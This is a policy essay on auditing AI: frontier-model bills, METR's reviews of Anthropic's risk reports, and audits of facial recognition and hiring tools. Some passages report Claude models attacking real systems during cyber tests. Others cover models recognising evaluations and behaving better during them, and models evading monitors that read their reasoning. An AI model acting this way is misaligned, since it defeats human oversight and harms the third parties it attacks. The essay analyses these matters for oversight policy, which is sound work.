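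A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does little about incidents nobody has noticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

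The January case came to light through the preparation of records for an outside reviewer, and a 72-hour rule would not have revealed it any sooner. This is a good argument for combining incident reports with audits. It's unclear whether the FRONTIER Act would have required Anthropic to report any of the four cases, since the bill doesn't define loss of control. The term may or may not cover a model that attacks a stranger's computer while following instructions for what it has been told is a simulation.

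### Testing by the government

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy within 90 days of becoming law. The bill covers anyone who develops, owns or substantially modifies an AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. It has no revenue test, so Alder, the invented company with heavy spending and few sales, would have the same duties as Cedar.

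The department could request a system's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and detailed information about its design and training.

The department would estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The definition covers loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", which means deceiving the people who design or operate the system. It also covers significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets, which would be very hard to measure in a laboratory. Testers would try at least as hard to get past a system's safeguards as real attackers are likely to. Where feasible, the department would also arrange classified assessments by independent outsiders.

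Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks found. But the bill sets no pass mark, and it doesn't require a company to wait for the results before releasing a model. A developer that had handed over everything on request could release the model the day after receiving an alarming report.

A company that refuses to take part is barred from releasing its system and faces a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. The fine applies to the refusal itself, so a developer that withheld its weights for 30 days would owe at least $30 million even if it had released nothing. For Alder, that would be at least three-quarters of its $40 million revenue over three years.

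The results would be used to help design a permanent system. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight, including possible licensing requirements, and then update it every year. The programme would also develop options, including nationalisation, for controlling artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

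Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new funding and gives the department no formal power to regulate developers. It argues that compulsory disclosure backed by fines would still amount to regulation in practice, and that active regulation is certain to follow. The first claim seems right, since a company would have to give up some of its most valuable secrets to stay in business. Further regulation would depend on Congress, which is free to ignore the department's recommendations. The idea has support beyond the bill's two sponsors. A U.S. Senate draft from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has sections with the same headings as the bill's participation duty and testing programme.

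The Energy Department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so its staff can check a model's answers against secrets that most private auditors may never see. But collecting the weights of every frontier model in one department would create an attractive target for spies, and the bill contains no security rules for storing the weights.

Testing can itself cause harm. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Mythos 5 was running without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.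 A new American programme would need similar precautions from the start, particularly as it would be testing unreleased models.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

To judge Cedar's safeguards adequate under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have to find that the model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In its simplest form, the comparison is:

anticipated benefits > probability of catastrophe × harm if it happens

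Suppose the IVO is worried that terrorists could use Cedar's model to start a pandemic that kills a million people. If it values each life at $10 million, which is in the region of the figures that US agencies use, the harm comes to $10 trillion. It then has to estimate the probability, perhaps like this:

- There is a 1 in 10 chance in a given year that a capable group tries to use the model.
- If a group tries, there is a 1 in 10 chance that it gets past the safeguards.
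- If it gets past them, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model's help turns a failed attack into a successful one.

Multiplying the three estimates gives a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 and an expected loss of $1 billion. If the model's benefits are worth $5 billion a year, Cedar passes comfortably. But if each estimate is too low by a factor of just over two, the true probability is about 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion, and Cedar fails.

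No assessor can estimate these numbers that precisely. The safeguards are the easiest part to measure, because testers can attack them repeatedly. If testers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts succeed takes about 30,000 attempts without a success. Software can make that many, but a real attacker may try something the testers never thought of. And no experiment can measure how likely a terrorist group is to try.

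The science is even less developed for the risk that a model escapes human control. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) adds that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify cleanly, and that talk of auditing them puts "the cart before the horse". Cotra recommends that outside investigators concentrate on producing new evidence about the risks. If Cotra is right, the assessors' findings may be more useful than their verdict in an IVO's reports.

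Benefits are also hard to estimate. The bill doesn't specify who has to benefit, or what the benefits should be compared with. Cedar's customers might value its model at $50 billion a year, but if a rival sells one that is nearly as good, the world would lose far less than that without Cedar's. The company would also supply much of the evidence, and it has a strong incentive to be optimistic.

Comparing totals can also let a developer skip a safeguard that is worth its price. With benefits of $50 billion, Cedar would pass even at a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a million deaths, which is an average of 1,000 deaths a year. Suppose a $10 million filter would halve that risk. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour buying it, because it prevents $5 billion of expected harm, but the bill's definition wouldn't require it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. The bill lets the Under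 Secretary set minimum requirements for assessments, so that official could fix this by making IVOs consider the cost and effect of each further safeguard.

The standard has some merit, because a rule that allowed no catastrophic risk would probably ban every frontier model, and regulators also weigh benefits against risks when they approve medicines. But nobody can measure the risk of a pandemic in a clinical trial, the way drug companies measure side effects.

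### What outside reviewers have found

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are probably the closest thing so far to an adequacy assessment. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on goals their developer did not intend) as low, up from very low in February. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with a chain of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

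METR published its review of this argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

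METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because Anthropic's models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to the safeguards and to the training meant to align the models. This reassurance is weak because it will not last as models improve. METR also found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A month later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

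The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Whatever Anthropic's reasons for the cuts, someone who read only the published report would have thought too highly of the monitoring.

An earlier review shows why an assessor should judge a company's evidence separately from its conclusion. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Part of the argument rested on a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. Based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence,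 including its own tests of the model.

METR got much deeper access for its next review of this subject, including a private version of the August report and extensive other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A compliance auditor under the FRONTIER Act could face the same uncertainty. If a framework requires extra safeguards above a threshold, the auditor has to decide whether a model has crossed it before judging whether the company has complied. That decision may take as much technical judgment as an adequacy assessment.

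### What auditors need to see

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI adviser Miles Brundage, works on how outsiders could audit AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which Brundage wrote with more than 30 co-authors, proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels". Level 1 is roughly what happens today, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models, according to The Decoder. Level 4 is "treaty-grade", meaning strong enough to support an agreement between countries.

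AVERI also wants auditors to examine whole organisations, as Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed in a Lawfare interview. Tests of the released model with its filters running would have missed the problem with the contractor filters, for example, because it lay in how the company had set up one group of users.

Anthropic moved towards this kind of access in October, when it began giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. It wants evaluators to see that material and publish their reasoned conclusions. This access is voluntary, so Anthropic could narrow or withdraw it.

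The FRONTIER Act would give both compliance auditors and IVOs a legal right of access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably needed, including unredacted documents. The compliance auditor's access would be weaker, though, because the company could make that auditor work on its premises and could restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor who couldn't copy a log might find it hard to prove later what was in it. Any security rules for an IVO would have to be "narrowly tailored", and the IVO would have to describe in its report any material limit on its access.

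The public would see less, because a company could redact trade secrets, cybersecurity details, its methods of preventing risks, and anything that might endanger public safety or national security. It would have to describe what it removed and why. If federal officials or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction in an IVO's report went too far, they could ask the Under Secretary to review it, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide.

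Such redactions can remove most of the evidence that matters. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a reasonable worry, and partly a safety concern. But much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders had to trust METR's judgment on points where experts might disagree.

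Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can judge the evaluators. Otherwise a company could hire a friendly evaluator without outsiders knowing. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this problem, because the Under Secretary would receive each IVO report in full and, like the US Attorney General, could demand the supporting material. But independent scientists would still see only the redacted version, and the bill exempts the assessment material held by the Under Secretary from freedom of information requests.

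The rules for compliance audits are less clear. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General only a redacted copy on request, while another requires the company to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. Together, they seem to let the Under Secretary see the whole audit but give the Attorney General only the redacted copy, even though the Attorney General might have to take the company to court over the audit.

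### Models that recognise a test

Even an auditor with complete access may get misleading results if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Brundage calls designing evaluations that can't be deceived the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker that programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. An AI model could learn to do something similar even if no one at the developer intended it.

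Developers already see signs that their models can recognise tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document released with the model in November 2026, recorded more signs than before that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This limitation matters to the report's main argument because the claim that Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment rests partly on tests of how the models behave.

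Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see it misbehave in only 0.1% of tests, and will think it ten times safer than it is. Running more tests will only make this wrong estimate more precise. If the model recognises every test, the testers will see no misbehaviour.

An auditor can make tests more realistic, or look for signs in a model's reasoning that it suspects it is being tested. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill calls for "blind model evaluations" where feasible, but doesn't define the term. If it means only that the testers don't know whose model they are testing, blind evaluations would reduce testers' bias but wouldn't stop the model from recognising the test.

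Records of ordinary use avoid much of the problem, because they show what a model did during real work. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors access to these records where they reasonably need them. But an audit based on them can find misbehaviour only after it happens, which may be too late for the catastrophic risks the bill addresses. The records can also be ambiguous. In the four break-ins Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told it was in a simulation, so an auditor reading those transcripts would still have to work out whether it would have attacked a target it knew was real.

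## Auditing facial recognition and other high-risk systems

A face-matching program is easier to audit than a frontier model. It doesn't detect tests and behave better during them, and an auditor can count its errors because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. University researchers and government scientists have run such audits for years. But it is hard to predict from their results what will happen when a police department or a chain of shops uses the software.

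### How to measure a face match

Face recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, compares it with the list from another photograph, and produces a similarity score. The operator chooses a threshold, and any score above it counts as a match.

One-to-one matching checks whether two photographs show the same person. Phone unlocking and passport gates use it. One-to-many matching searches a database for a face, as police do with a picture of an unknown suspect.

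The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly counts as matches. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that it fails to match. NIST (2019) shows that raising the threshold for declaring a match produces fewer false matches but more missed ones. A vendor can therefore make either rate look good by letting the other get worse, so testers set every program to the same false match rate and compare their false non-match rates.

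Suppose police search for a robber in a database of a million faces, and the robber isn't in it. If the false match rate is one in a million per comparison, then:

expected false matches = 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

If police search a database of one million photos with software that makes an average of one false match per million comparisons, the search would more often than not point them to an innocent person. For a group with ten times the false match rate, the same search would almost certainly produce at least one false match, and ten on average.

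The figure of ten assumes that the higher rate applies to every comparison. In practice, software mostly confuses people of the same sex, similar age and similar ancestry. If the group makes up a tenth of the database, the search makes 100,000 comparisons at the higher rate and finds about one false match. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that the effect grows when both the database and the people searched for include the affected group. This matters for American police because Black people are overrepresented in arrest photographs.

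The formula also treats a search as a long series of one-to-one comparisons. Some search programs work differently, and NIST says testers have to measure those separately. Police can also ask for the 20 or 50 closest faces, whatever their scores, and all of those matches will be wrong if the culprit isn't in the database.

### The audits that changed the debate

Researchers found in 2012 that three commercial systems were least accurate on Black faces, according to *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Wild* (Learned-Miller, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2020). The subject got much more attention in 2018, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*.

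Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by sex and skin type. They then used commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ to classify each face as male or female. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but as many as 34.7% of darker-skinned women. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden most of this gap.

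In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on newer versions of the three programs and added programs from two companies that *Gender Shades* had not named.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, *Gender Shades* | Error for darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
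| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies improved, while the two newcomers had error rates close to those of the original three. Publicity probably explains much of this, but the results don't prove it, because five companies are a small sample and a company that knows which test it failed can work on that test in particular. Both studies also measured how well software guesses a person's sex, which is a different task from identifying someone, and a program could be good at one and bad at the other.

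In May 2019, Buolamwini (2019) warned a House committee that facial recognition was spreading with "little to no formal oversight". That December, NIST published a much larger study, which did measure identification. NIST ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people, drawn from police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

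Most of the algorithms were more accurate for some groups than for others, a disparity NIST called "demographic differentials". In one-to-one matching, many falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Missed matches varied much less, often by a factor of less than three. In searches of mugshots, Black women had the highest rates of false matches. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no large gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that developers can narrow these gaps by training on more varied photographs.

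NIST still tests algorithms as developers submit them. For its current table of false matches, last updated in March 2025, it compares high-quality portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000, then reports the best and worst rates among the groups. If an algorithm's rate is 1 in 100,000 for the best group and 1 in 2,000 for the worst, the worst rate is 50 times the best, even though the overall rate is the same as for every other algorithm. A police search of a million faces at that threshold would produce about 30 false matches, so a setting that works for checking passports can be far too loose for finding suspects.

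Missed matches depend heavily on the quality of the photograph, according to NIST. A camera may underexpose a dark-skinned person, for example, or sit at the wrong height for someone very tall. False matches between similar faces occur even in perfect photographs, and they can be more common in groups underrepresented in the training data. Better cameras will therefore reduce missed matches but may do little to reduce false ones.

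Facial recognition has become much more accurate overall. NIST's Patrick Grother, presenting results from 2017 to 2026, describes the gains as broad and durable but warns that users may keep running old algorithms. An audit of a vendor's latest version is little use to someone whose local police still run the one they bought in 2017. Grother's results also count missed matches at a fixed false match rate, so they can't be used to tell whether the gap between groups has closed.

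### A federal office for facial recognition

Four computer scientists, including Learned-Miller and Buolamwini, proposed a federal office for facial recognition in May 2020. They modelled it on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices. They wanted the office to be independent of industry and to employ people who could evaluate the software themselves, but they didn't specify where in the government it should sit.

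Under this plan, a manufacturer would first have to define its product's intended use. No system recognises everyone in all lighting, so the definition would cover the people the product should recognise, who may operate it and where, the image quality it needs, and the decisions it may support. It could also list prohibited uses, much as a medicine's label lists patients who should not take it.

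The intended use would determine the risk class:

- **Low risk:** sorting personal photographs, or adding digital hats and glasses to them
- **Medium risk:** checking a face for a driver's licence renewal, or unlocking a phone
- **High risk:** searching for a suspect in a database of felons, or judging from a face whether someone is suitable for a job

The manufacturer could suggest a class, but the office would decide. The same software can belong in more than one class, depending on its use. If police used a photo-sorting app to search for felons, the app would need the approval required for high-risk systems.

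For high-risk systems, approval would come in two stages. The office would first approve a system for a type of use, such as use in shops. Someone would then have to assess each site before the system was installed there. This process is modeled on medicine, where the FDA approves a drug for sale and a doctor decides whether a particular patient should take it.

After release, manufacturers and users of medium-risk and high-risk systems would have to keep statistics on false matches, missed matches and reported harms. If a system kept making the same errors, the office might order a recall.

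Dogwood, the invented company that sells facial recognition to police departments, might define its product as a tool for trained examiners who search clear photographs of adults. It might also prohibit searches based on sketches and state that a match is a lead and never sufficient grounds for an arrest. The office could check the false match rate at little expense. Photographs of 3,000 people from one group form about 4.5 million pairs, so a false match rate of one in a million would produce four or five false matches, and a rate ten times as high would produce about 45. Each photograph appears in many pairs, which makes the estimate less precise than one from 4.5 million independent pairs, but a tenfold difference would be hard to miss.

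Assessing each police department would take far more work. An assessor would have to examine the department's database, camera images, threshold and training, and find out what officers do after a match. The United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies. If a fifth of them used the software and each assessment took one person two weeks, the first round would take about 144 years of staff time. In medicine, hundreds of thousands of licensed doctors share this work, but facial recognition has no equivalent profession.

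The office would also save time by comparing a new product with similar ones it had already assessed, as the FDA does with medical devices. But if it approved a product merely for being no worse than an older one, the older product's faults would become the standard.

Learned-Miller and colleagues see flaws in the FDA as a model. They point out that drug trials often excluded groups such as women of childbearing age, and that researchers developed children's asthma drugs mainly by studying white patients. They want the new office to assess risks to different populations from the start. They also allow for outright bans on some uses.

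The Blumenthal-Hawley framework of 2023 has much in common with the 2020 proposal, including licences, testing before deployment and incident reports. But it mentions "high-risk situations" only briefly, without dividing them into classes or setting out a process for approving particular uses. The 2020 proposal is therefore a better guide to what an auditor of facial recognition would do.

### From the laboratory to the shop and the street

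The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misbehaviour, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Rite Aid's 'reckless' use of AI facial recognition tech earns 5-year ban*. The system compared customers' faces with a database of "persons of interest" and alerted staff when it found a match. Most entries had the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

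In a December 2023 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, alleged that false facial recognition matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian communities than in mainly white ones (FTC, 2023). The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* recounts that staff searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

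Many of the alleged failures were in how Rite Aid ran the system, and a laboratory test of the algorithm would not have caught them. According to the FTC, the company put low-quality images in the database, did not regularly test accuracy after deployment, and did not train staff properly. A later version added a way for employees to report bad matches and required them to use it, but Rite Aid did not make sure they did.

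The FTC said that in one five-day period, the system sent more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle, all for the same picture in the database. One person could not plausibly have visited all those stores in that time, so a clerk with a spreadsheet of alerts could have found the problem without knowing anything about AI. This is a good argument for requiring users to keep error statistics.

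Even excellent software can produce mostly false alerts when few of the people it scans are on the list. Suppose a retail chain has a watchlist of 10,000 faces and a false match rate of one in ten million. Each customer who isn't on the list then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off an alert. If one customer in 10,000 is on the list, and the system catches 90% of those, 10,000 visits will produce about ten false alerts and 0.9 true ones, so about eleven in twelve alerts will be wrong.

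Rite Aid disputed the allegations about facial recognition but agreed to a settlement that banned it from using the technology for five years. The order also required independent assessments, notice to consumers and deletion of data, according to EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid's Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*. Rite Aid had used the system for eight years and had stopped three years before the settlement. The FTC was enforcing a general law after the harm had occurred and had no power to approve the system beforehand.

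A false facial recognition match can lead police to arrest the wrong person. Officers held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to false matches. *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed two lawsuits over such arrests this year, in Maryland in April and in Florida in June.

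The nine known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition are a minimum. That is a small number for a country that makes millions of arrests a year, but police may treat a face match as an investigative lead and never disclose it, so a person who was wrongly arrested might not know that software was involved. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches the police made and how many led to an arrest.

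Immigration agents now carry a facial recognition app, Mobile Fortify, on their phones. It lets them photograph someone they encounter and search for the face in several government databases. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, describe how agents used the app in Minnesota during an enforcement campaign that Minneapolis estimates led to 4,000 arrests. They argue that the technology can extend surveillance to citizens as well as immigrants, and that its unequal effects often escape scrutiny.

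An auditor testing that claim would need the numbers of scans, matches and wrong matches, and records of what happened to the people involved, all broken down by group. Handheld photographs taken outdoors are also harder to match correctly than the portraits NIST uses to measure false matches. The FTC couldn't obtain these records through a case like the one against Rite Aid, because it polices businesses, not federal agencies. The oversight body in the 2023 framework might not be able to either, because Blumenthal and Hawley gave it authority to audit companies seeking licences but did not mention the agencies that use their products.

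### What happened when New York City required audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has audited the tool for bias within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

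The main calculation is the "impact ratio", which compares groups' selection rates. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that published a ratio of 0.3 would have complied with it, although the employer might well face a lawsuit under other laws.

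For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked whether 391 employers had published audit reports and notices. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached another way. An employer that gives a software score 40% of the weight and an interview 60% therefore doesn't need an audit, but would need one for the same software if it reversed the weights. Outsiders can't see the weights, so they can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

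Employers also have a financial reason not to publish audit results. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 over a year, but a published audit with bad results could help applicants win a much larger discrimination case.

The published audits also have problems. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, gathered every one they could find up to November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. These came from only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The law lets an employer rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that published the audit. About one report in six used test data instead of real applicants, and some of those relied on scores from a random number generator, which can't reveal anything about the software.

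Missing data caused more trouble. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the calculations left those people out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If the software selected *s* of the *a* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* more applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

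*s* ÷ (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *x*)

Both limits assume that all the applicants whose group is unknown belonged to the group in question. The lower limit assumes that the software rejected all of them, and the upper limit assumes that it selected all of them.

In the example above, suppose 50 more people had applied without giving their sex. If all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be as low as 40 ÷ 150 = 0.27 if none were selected, or as high as 90 ÷ 150 = 0.6 if all were. With the men's rate at 0.5, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2, so an audit's reported ratio of 0.8 could be far from the true one.

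In the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. The share fell to 28% when Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones. The second assumption is more realistic, but it still leaves many results that might hide a problem.

City officials rarely challenged the audits. The State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Enforcement depended on complaints, and 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline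 never reached the right department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since ordered a study of how these tools affect employees.

A federal oversight body could avoid some of these failures more easily than a city can. New York could impose duties on local employers but had no authority over software companies elsewhere, so auditors often lacked the vendor's data. A federal body could require vendors to provide that data and audit a product on behalf of all its customers. It could also keep every audit in a public register, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend, so nobody would have to search hundreds of company websites.

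Coverage would still be hard to define, because the employer usually knows more than anyone else about how much a tool influences its decisions. A simple remedy would be to cover any software that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer gives it. Some harmless tools would then need an audit, but employers would lose the easiest way to avoid one, which is to claim that a tool has little influence.

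### Why the frontier bills leave these systems out

The audits in the FRONTIER Act and the June draft apply only to developers of general-purpose models. Supporters presented the June draft mainly as a federal version of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter from Demand Progress and many other organisations. Supporters also said states could still regulate how people deploy AI.

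This division makes some sense. States and cities have been regulating facial recognition for years, and Texas has won large settlements over biometric data under its own law. Congress may also find a narrow bill easier to pass. According to House records, the FRONTIER Act was referred to the committees on energy and commerce and on science. Rules for police and immigration agents would probably have involved the Judiciary Committee as well and led to a much more partisan fight.

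A state can restrict its own police and the companies that operate there, but it generally can't tell federal immigration agents which software to use. Only Congress, the courts or the agencies themselves can do that.

The Demand Progress letter questions whether the line between developing AI and deploying it would hold. If an algorithm denies loans because of race, it argues, the developer has to fix it in training, so a company could challenge a state rule against such bias as a rule on development. This is a stronger objection to the June draft's preemption than to its audits.

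Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus, said the draft would not work "because there's a lot of issues it does not cover". According to 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*, Lieu also described intense opposition from civil rights, labour and AI safety groups, including the ACLU, and said a Democratic commission would propose its own framework by the end of the year. In August, after a Senate committee considered several technology bills, The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* (2026) called for an enforceable federal law to protect people against bias and discrimination.

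Two pending bills would cover the systems that the frontier bills omit, in very different ways. The first, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), would rely on evaluation and has a section on evaluations before deployment and impact assessments afterwards. MeriTalk reported that the bill would apply to AI used for important decisions in employment, criminal justice, health care and public accommodations, which include shops. On paper, that could cover a hiring tool in New York, a police face search and a system like Rite Aid's.

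The Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act would bar federal agencies from using biometric systems without explicit authorisation from Congress, according to Kimery (2026), in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*. Five Democrats, including Representative Pramila Jayapal and Senator Ed Markey, reintroduced it on 25 September 2026. Mills reports that states would also have to pass matching bans to qualify for certain federal grants.

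Supporters of a moratorium can argue that a system that never picked the wrong person would be even better at recording who attended a protest or a place of worship. Auditors can measure a system's error rate, but better audits can't resolve this objection. Learned-Miller and colleagues raised the same concern, although they thought a federal office could manage many other uses. Audits make most sense for uses that the public would accept if the software worked, such as checking a driver's licence. For tracking crowds, Congress would first have to decide whether to allow the use at all.

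## Private auditors: who licenses them and who pays them

Under the FRONTIER Act, government employees would do very little auditing. They would write the rules, license private auditors called independent verification organizations (IVOs), and read the reports. The IVOs would examine the companies, and each company would choose and pay its own auditor.

Money is one reason for this arrangement. Ordinary civil service salaries stop a little below $200,000 a year, and a leading AI company can pay an experienced safety researcher several times that. A private auditor can pay closer to the market rate, and Congress doesn't have to fund it. If Cedar, the invented company in the top tier, paid its IVO $20 million a year, the fee would be about 0.4% of the roughly $5 billion Cedar spends on AI each year.

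Supporters also expect private firms to adapt faster. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the IVO model and promotes it to legislators, argues that any testing method written into a statute will soon be out of date. It wants the government to set one public standard, license competing firms to test against it, and revoke the licences of firms that do poor work. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, sees outside evaluation as a way to build expertise beyond the executive branch and to properly examine what happens inside AI companies.

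The government would still need its own experts. To license an auditor, the Under Secretary has to decide whether its methods are good enough, which takes much the same knowledge as using them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out that the only basis for the Under Secretary's post is a single line in the bill's definitions, and that the Under Secretary must issue all the required regulations within 180 days of the law passing.

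### What an honest report can cost

Suppose Cedar's IVO earns $4 million a year in profit from the contract and expects to keep it for ten years. Ignoring interest, the contract is worth $40 million to the IVO. If a failing report made Cedar 25 percentage points more likely to hire someone else, honestly reporting a failure would cost the IVO $10 million on average.

The FRONTIER Act addresses a simpler version of this problem. It bars a company from making payment for a compliance audit, or the amount, depend on the result, and it bars either party from having a financial interest in the other. But Cedar's IVO could earn the same fee for a pass or a fail and still lose $10 million by failing its client.

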